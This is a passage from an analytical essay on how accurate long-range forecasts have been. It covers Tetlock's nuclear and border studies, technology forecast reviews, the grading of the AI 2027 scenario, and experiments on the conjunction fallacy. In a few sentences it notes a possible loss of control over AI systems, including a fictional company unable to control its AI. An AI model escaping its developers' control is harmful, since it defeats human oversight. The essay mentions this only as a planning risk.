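The base-rate rows show the score someone would have gotten by assigning every case a probability equal to the true frequency of change over that period. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this baseline is hard to beat.

The nuclear specialists easily beat the benchmark at both 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they put the average probability of a change in nuclear status at 72% for countries where one occurred and 9% for the rest. Other forecasters put it at 52% and 13%. One person wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons and became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

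Specialists had no advantage on borders at any horizon, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast per year as on nuclear weapons. Borders changed in 10% of cases within 5 years and in 23% within 25, and Brier scores naturally rise as events become less rare, so some of that growth doesn't reflect lost skill. But the forecasters' lead over the baseline also shrank, from about a third less error at 5 and 10 years to about a tenth less at 25 years.

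Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering steps needed to build a bomb are much better understood than the political causes of a border change. Knowing whether a country has a weapons programme and feels threatened also helps forecasters. If this is right, long-range forecasts work best for events that need slow and visible preparation.

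The researchers deliberately chose two easy topics, which seldom change and have known warning signs, because nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead. About 65% of answers were zero. Someone who answered zero to every nuclear question would have been right 88% of the time, even over 25 years. The specialists' advantage also depends heavily on the judgments of about fifteen people on three countries.

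In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better. A single event can reverse such a ranking, which makes it hard for planners to choose which experts to trust about catastrophes.

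People also tend to miscalculate how risk accumulates over long horizons. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 10% risk in every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Forecasters whose short-range forecasts were 10% or more mostly raised their long-range forecasts by less than the formula implies. Extending a short-range estimate this way makes the long-range estimate too low, unless the risk per period is falling.

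### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites have far more data, but over shorter horizons. PredictionBook and Metaculus let hobbyists record probabilities and see how well they did. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and found that accuracy appeared to improve at longer horizons. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts both less than a year ahead and one to three years ahead, 0.149 at three to five years, and 0.140 beyond five. On Metaculus, the score rose from 0.151 for forecasts under a year ahead to about 0.17 for longer ones.

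*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an earlier analysis of the same two sites by niplav, separates three comparisons that these averages combine. Across all forecasts, the correlation between forecast horizon and Brier score was tiny on both sites, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Across questions, longer-running ones drew slightly more accurate forecasts on PredictionBook, but there was no detectable relationship on Metaculus. Within a question, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites.

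These findings are compatible. Suppose a forecaster considers whether a share price will rise this month and whether astronauts will land on Mars within five years. The price rises and nobody lands on Mars. She gives the price rise 50% at the start of the month and 70% near the end, for squared errors of 0.25 and 0.09. She gives the landing 10% five years ahead and 1% in the last month, for squared errors of 0.01 and 0.0001. Her forecasts on each question improve as the date approaches, but her five-year forecast about Mars is more accurate than her last forecast about the share price because the Mars question was easier. Statisticians use the term *Simpson's paradox* for a pattern that holds within each group but disappears or flips when the groups are combined.

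People probably choose easier questions when they ask about the distant future. Population and climate are slow to change and have good models, whereas many short-range questions are about elections and markets. Dillon did not control for difficulty. He and niplav could also score only questions that had already been settled, which leaves out most of the very long-range ones because the sites are so young.

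Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem but has another. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of hitting a city in any given year, and nobody can predict the day. On 1 January, the best forecast for "an earthquake by 31 December" is 50%, which scores 0.25. If there has been none by 1 December, the best forecast is about 6%, with an expected score of about 0.05. The score improves about fivefold because there is less time left for an earthquake, not because anyone has become better at predicting them. Some of the decline in the Good Judgment Project's chart may have the same cause.

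Comparing forecasts across different questions probably understates how much accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, while comparing forecasts within a question probably overstates it. Tetlock and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about the same countries at three horizons. The Metaculus data don't show even roughly when forecasts there become useless. When niplav fitted one curve to the data, forecasts became almost as bad as guessing at a horizon of 3.6 years, but with another curve this happened at only 75 days.

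Dillon found that events on both sites happened less often than people forecast, and the gap seemed to grow with the forecast horizon. He fitted a rough correction to half of the PredictionBook data, which would lower a 60% forecast more than five years ahead to about 41%. A similar discount may not suit every distant scenario, because Tetlock's forecasters made errors in both directions. They overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by six percentage points on average. They also underestimated border changes, although this error was statistically significant only at five years.

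### Technology forecasts: whether and when

Forecasts about technology are closer to what AI planners need, but studies of their accuracy have produced very different results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of longer ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gave forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 an average accuracy of 76%.

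Much of the difference comes from how the two studies defined success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, and they accepted a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right and Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong. People seem to be much better at forecasting whether a technology will arrive than when. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at forecasting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods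 were best at forecasting when.

Kott and Perconti's sources ranged from a think-tank report to a 1991 adventure novel, and much of the language was vague. They left out publications with too little technical detail or no clear date, and vague statements such as "growing role of information". They reworded the remaining 81 forecasts and removed the caveats. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, the graders saw only a prediction that it would be. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields and gave partial credit to those that were partly right. They often had to guess what the author had meant, and different graders may have guessed differently.

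Removing caveats probably lowered the scores, while discarding vague statements may have raised them. A more serious limitation is that nobody counted the important technologies the forecasters had failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider such misses just as serious as false predictions, since a country can be unprepared for a weapon it didn't foresee.

Forecasts about information technology did best. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. They cite a similar result from Albright, who checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to steady trends in the cost and capability of computing that were already visible in 1967.

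*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those 10 years ahead, and that forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. The study covered the economy, population, energy and other subjects as well as technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents. They wrote rules for interpreting vague words, excluded eight forecasts that were causal or used terms like "perhaps", and rated how much interpretation each of the others needed. They could verify only 435 forecasts, and analysed 423 of those.

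The result is less encouraging for long-range planning than it sounds, because Mullins used the same 30% rule, which allows larger errors at longer horizons. A 10-year forecast had to be right to within 3 years and a 30-year forecast to within 9, so forecasts at both horizons could have equal success rates even if the 30-year errors were about three times as large. For a company deciding when to start a data centre that takes four years to build, a nine-year error could make the building useless. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which often led to odd verdicts.

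### What this means for AI scenarios

Accuracy declined at different rates in these records. On the Good Judgment Project's questions, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year ahead, while the best forecasters still did much better than chance. Specialists could tell likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones over 25 years, but on questions about borders, forecasters' lead over the base rate had shrunk considerably by then. Authors in the 1990s were often right about which military technologies would exist a generation later, but Fye and colleagues' results suggest that few people can predict that far ahead when a technology will appear.

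The chance that a detail proves correct, *q*, depends on the type of detail as well as the horizon, and dates seem especially likely to be wrong. Suppose a scenario set 25 years ahead includes four new technologies. If each has a 0.76 chance of existing by then, as in Kott and Perconti's sample, the chance that all four do is 0.76⁴, or about 0.33. If the writer also dates one of them, and that date has a 0.14 chance of being close enough, the figure falls to 0.76³ × 0.14, or about 0.06. The two rates come from different samples and the calculation assumes independence, so the result is only a rough guide.

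None of these numbers transfers directly to AI planning. Computing forecasts have done relatively well when they followed steady trends, and AI has some steady trends too. But planners can't infer from a trend in AI capabilities who will use AI, against whom, or how governments will respond, and those questions seem closer to the ones about borders. The long-range successes also came mostly from forecasts about things that rarely change. "No change" was a good forecast about nuclear weapons for 25 years, but it would be a very poor forecast of AI capabilities over two. Forecasts of a loss of control over AI systems have no base rate to start from.

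The distinction between visible preparation and sudden choices may carry over to AI better than the numbers do. A country has to gather chips and electricity before it can train a leading AI model, much as it has to obtain fissile material before it can build a nuclear bomb. But a criminal group deciding which water company to attack may leave no trace before the attack.

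## How detailed AI scenarios and AI forecasts have fared

AI forecasters have a much shorter record than military and geopolitical forecasters, but theirs includes long, dated scenarios with dozens of interdependent details, which the older records lack. The most thoroughly graded is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes how an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then AI research, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. By the end of 2027, this leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

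*AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy and tries to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true. But he said it is valuable to work through the details and offer specific hypotheses, "even if a particular one is unlikely".

### Grading a story by its speed

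A scenario as long as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so checking whether all of it came true is of little use. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead estimated a multiplier for each quantity, comparing its real rate of progress with the rate in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

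OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion by October, six months after publication. On a simple count of months, the multiplier is two divided by six, or about a third.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027" and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. They then applied the slower pace to the rest of the scenario. In the original, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would start after about 32 months and end after about 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected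 growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. It comes from sorting 15 predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule but counted as only one category. For example, if those seven were all at 100% and the other eight, in four categories, were all at 50%, the average prediction would be at 73% and the average category at 60%.

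Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they were more worried about what AI could do with computing power than about how much of it companies would have. Their reason is sensible, but the choice has large consequences. At 84% of the predicted pace, the transition would end around mid-2028, eleven months earlier than at 65%. Scenario writers could avoid this problem by publishing a grading rule with the scenario.

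Another result depended on which version of the prediction Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tracks the 80% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% horizon is shorter for the same model because the model has to succeed more often. Lifland and Kokotajlo found it growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had shown readers in 2025, which contained an error.

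Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario later in 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at 70–90%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, so the rise does not by itself show a speed-up. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had gone badly.

The qualitative grades are more subjective, and the AI Futures Project was grading its own work. It counted as correct the prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models, though a reader objected that the scenario had never defined the word. It also admitted that its passage on training models to follow a written specification was an easy prediction, because it was already true when the scenario was published.

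### Late predictions and wrong ones

A single multiplier works if a scenario predicts the right events and only gets their speed wrong, but it can't represent a predicted event that never happens. The table separates these two kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified, in the first row, is a set of 500 real programming problems.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Type of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
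| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Date: progress was slower |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Date: growth was slightly faster |
| Valuations reach $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Date: progress was slower |
| Leading company's head start in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Content |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Content, unless it happens later |

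An error in a forecast's dates is fairly harmless if it leads a planner to buy the right equipment too early. The planner has tied up money and may have to justify the purchase, but the equipment will still be useful.

Errors in a scenario's content can lead a planner to prepare for the wrong thing. A company nine months ahead of its rivals could spend several of those months checking whether its AI is safe, but a company one month ahead could not do so without losing its lead. Karnofsky's nearcast relied on a similar assumption, that a hypothetical AI company called Magma could delay a system by 6 to 24 months. If the leading companies are within two months of each other, a safety plan that depends on the leader pausing alone will fail whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. The leader would need to prepare an agreement with its rivals instead.

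Both content errors are about competition and politics. The forecasts about what AI can do were mostly wrong about dates, some too early and others too late. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before an AI has comparable hacking skills in *AI 2027*. The older records show a similar difference between technical and political forecasts, since specialists could forecast who would build a bomb but not which countries' borders would change. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, though.

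### How the authors' own dates moved

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. These views are consistent, since a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2027. Many readers missed the distinction, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website to explain it.

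Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an *automated coder* was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In April 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median now at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Some of the change came from new data. New models had continued a fast trend in time horizons, and the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Some also came from reinterpreting the data. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's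 Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

In August they added two more ways of forecasting the same milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They said they felt somewhat more confident after the three methods gave similar dates.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds by more than they had thought at all likely. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by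 November. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

People outside Anthropic can't check much of the evidence for this change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

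For a planner, the size of these changes may matter more than their direction. In January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder left six years to prepare, enough to build the secured data centre, which takes four. By November, he expected an even more capable system within about a year. His forecast had shifted by more than the four years needed to build the data centre. If he is right, a planner who waited for the dates to settle before starting to build would now finish too late.

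### Ahead of schedule and behind it in the same month

In November 2026, whether reality was ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it depended on what people measured. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also read METR's report as placing events several months ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

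Time horizons showed the opposite. On a central trajectory from the model behind *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon would reach about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 27 hours to 120 would take nearly eight months. Reaching an 80% horizon of 120 hours would take longer, because those models' 80% horizon must be less than 27 hours.

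This comparison has several limitations. METR tested public models, and companies may have better unreleased ones. The new tasks also differ from those used for the scenario. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons themselves were less reliable. One plausible kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even 2.3 times 27 hours is only about 62 hours, roughly half of what the scenario requires.

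Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planner who extends a straight line through the early data could misjudge later years.

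Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger in ordinary work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs inside the companies. At 80% success, the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as those the companies reported. A hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though lower numbers are expected because real research is messier than a benchmark task with a checkable answer.

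These findings may be compatible. AI might greatly speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks while people still handle the long, messy ones. METR's estimate of the speed-up may also be too high. But a planner who had tracked only one of these measures would have drawn a confident conclusion about how much time she had left, and picking a different measure would have reversed it.

### Earlier scenarios, and the ones nobody remembers

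*AI 2027* drew attention partly because Kokotajlo had written a detailed AI scenario before. His 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI year by year, before ChatGPT existed. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date could take the earlier essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

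Its errors were also partly about dates. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to match people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which did not appear on anything like the scale he described. The late dates would have been more dangerous for a planner than the propaganda error, because she would have been preparing for events that had already happened.

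The other well-known example is "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, enormous spending on data centres, and a race between the United States and China that would draw in both governments. Spending and capabilities have roughly followed his account. He expected a company to reach $100 billion in annual revenue from AI by mid-2026, but in March 2026 the closest had about $60 billion or less. If a company reaches $100 billion a year late, he will have been wrong about the date.

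He wrongly predicted that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. In 2026, Chinese companies' open models were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. A planner who believed him would have concentrated on securing a few American companies and had nothing ready for a criminal group with a capable model on its own computers. As with *AI 2027*, the Chinese government had not made the all-out push he described.

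These examples may overstate how well detailed AI scenarios do, because people remember the ones that did well. Suppose 1,000 people each write a scenario with ten details, and each detail has an even chance of being right. About eleven people will get nine or more right by luck, and readers will later share those eleven scenarios. A fair test would cover all the AI scenarios that people wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones. *AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect, because it was famous before most of its dates had passed and would have been hard to drop quietly if it had failed.

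### Forecasts without a story

Some forecasters give numbers without a scenario. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast a set of measures for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped analyse the answers from 421 forecasters.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
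| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

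The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but worse on other outcomes. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year when many of them expected it to double or triple.

Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that AI would give much help to people without expert training. For someone planning against biological attacks, that mistake matters more than a forecast that misses a programming test score by several points.

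Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the results would be extremely bad. Those who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

More cautious forecasters have made larger errors. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

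Forecasters can also go wrong when they try to correct for past underestimates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The match may be partly luck, because she was forecasting results on tasks like METR's old ones, and the new ones are harder. But her original range was wide enough to include the November figure, and her revised guess was nearly four times that figure.

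The two approaches can be compared directly in only a few places. *AI 2027* and the survey both overestimated SWE-bench scores. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was only about 10% too low, while the survey's median was 47% too low. However, *AI 2027* was written months after the survey, with newer figures, and its revenue forecast covered one company instead of three. So the record doesn't show whether telling a story makes forecasts more or less accurate.

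Forecasts and scenarios differ more clearly in what a planner can do with them. If she learns that there is a 20% chance of AI reaching a time horizon above 40 hours, she can decide how much a precaution is worth, but she can't tell from the number which precaution to take. A scenario can suggest one by describing who is using the AI and what goes wrong. But *AI 2027* attaches no probability to most of its events, so she can't tell from it how much to spend.

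### Writing a policy into a scenario

The AI Futures Project also wants people to use detailed scenarios to find faults in plans, which doesn't require the scenarios to come true. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, October 2025) challenges anyone with an AI policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each person or government in the story is acting on its incentives.

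Their example of retraining shows how this might work. Governments have often responded to automation by helping workers learn new jobs. If AI does all office work as well as people do, the displaced workers could move into manual jobs, but the writer has to explain whether there are enough of those jobs and how soon AI researchers will automate them too. Someone who recommends "retraining" in general can avoid both questions.

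Writing a later scenario in detail exposed a gap in its authors' own plans. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities as well. This is a good argument for detail even over long horizons, because a broad scenario that ended in "an international agreement" could easily have hidden the need to start developing the technology early.

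A policy can also fail the test because the writer chose the wrong scenario. Turner and Kokotajlo consider a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain may be unable to control its AI and has a Chinese competitor two months behind, so the threat of lawsuits does little to change its decision. But liability might work well against careless companies whose products help criminals. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this but reply that the exercise at least forces people to say which future they have in mind. They also treat a scenario as a minimum requirement for a policy proposal, not as sufficient reason to adopt it.

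Their test of incentives also has a weakness. One reader replied that political leaders often act on ego or whim, and that an insult on television could change a country's AI policy without changing its interests. A scenario in which every government behaves sensibly may leave out the crises that planners most need to prepare for.

Another common objection to detailed scenarios is false precision. A story follows one path, and Turner and Kokotajlo concede that it would be awkward to include probabilities, such as writing that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which details the author is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. Turner and Kokotajlo recommend footnotes, supplements and several scenarios with different starting points. These help careful readers, but *AI 2027* had plenty of footnotes and still needed a clarification that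 2027 was not the team's median forecast, so the title may have influenced readers more than the supporting documents did.

If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, officials who remember only the title of AI 2027 may ignore the next warning, even if the scenario was right about everything except the year. Its team has published forecasts regularly and reported changes in both directions. That is honest, and it gives attentive readers a record to judge. But someone who looked only occasionally would have seen the date move back by years and then forward by years, and might reasonably have stopped listening. Tying the story to a capability instead of a year would avoid some of this problem, but it would also have removed much of what made the scenario possible to grade.

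A scenario might also help cause what it describes. An official who reads that China will race to build superintelligence may decide that the United States has to race too, and Chinese officials who read the same story may draw the same conclusion about China. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation, and they included an ending in which development slows down. In 2026 the group published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what it thinks governments should do. A frightening scenario may instead persuade people to prevent what it describes. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the scenario had not been published.

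If a warning leads governments to slow AI down, its dates will turn out wrong because the warning worked. To avoid being judged inaccurate for this reason, the forecasters now predict only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A planner deciding what to build in 2027 must therefore estimate for herself how likely a slowdown is, which depends on the kind of political choice that *AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness" forecast least accurately.

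## Experiments on what scenarios do to judgement and decisions

Planners act on a scenario long before anyone knows whether it was accurate, so its effect on their judgement matters even if the scenario turns out to be wrong. Psychologists have studied that effect since the 1970s, usually by giving people different descriptions of the future and comparing their answers.

Their best-known finding is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. Whenever both A and B happen, A happens, so P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). The *q*ᵏ calculation applies the same rule one detail at a time.

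### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters rate a combination of future events as more probable than one of those events alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second estimate was more than three times the first. A question about oil, and one about floods that 245 students answered, produced the same pattern.

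| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the superpowers suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

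These probabilities are small, but the differences could still distort a budget. Suppose a break in relations would cost $10 billion and a government will spend up to the expected loss to prevent it. Based on the forecasters' estimates, it would spend up to $14 million to prevent any break, but up to $47 million to prevent only a break that comes with an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman think that people asked to judge the chance that Russia invades and the superpowers break off relations partly answer an easier question, which is how likely the superpowers are to break off relations if Russia invades. That probability is higher, so it raises their estimate. In another of their experiments, 58% of 115 students wrongly judged that a randomly selected man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of a different, unrelated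 man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. So about half of the errors seem to come from the link between age and heart attacks.

A cause has the most effect when it is plausible but readers wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The oil result may have been weaker because anyone who imagines a huge fall in oil consumption will think of high prices anyway. The maintenance firm in the invented water attack is a less obvious cause. A reader who doubts that criminals could cut off the water may find it easier to believe once she learns how they got in, even though attackers who must use that route have fewer ways to succeed.

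The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the possibility that the forecasters took "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion", which would have made their answers consistent. Each group saw only one version, so the first group had no invasion to exclude. Because the groups were separate, no individual forecaster contradicted himself. But in another test, 147 students estimated both the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave a higher figure for the second. People make far fewer of these errors when asked about a number of men instead of a percentage or probability. Planners might therefore do better by asking in how many of 1,000 possible versions of 2028 an attack occurs, though this extrapolates from questions about real groups of people.

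Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging by stories can make people too optimistic about their own plans. A plan's success makes a good story because each step follows naturally from the last. But the plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. A planner who has imagined the tankers arriving on time may therefore underestimate the chance that something delays them.

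### Imagining an event and splitting it into cases

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine one of the candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, though they had learned nothing that made it more probable. Earlier researchers had found that explaining how an event might happen made it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causes people thought up. Carroll suggested that the event might simply have become easier to imagine.

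The effect can extend to what people do. Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. This may help planners when officials believe a warning but don't act on it, as donors may have done before the famine in Somalia. A vivid scenario might lead them to spend money when a probability would not.

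People also give an event a higher probability when somebody lists the ways it could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking" the event in *Support Theory* (1994). People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

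The participants might have taken the list as a hint that its contents mattered. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, so it gave no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Practical experience doesn't remove the effect. In one experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches judged where a fictional missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways he could have left the search area gave a higher probability to his being outside it than those who had considered possibilities inside it. In a real search, how someone listed the possibilities could change where the teams looked. A government risk register could have a similar problem if it had eight entries for AI and one for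 "other technology".

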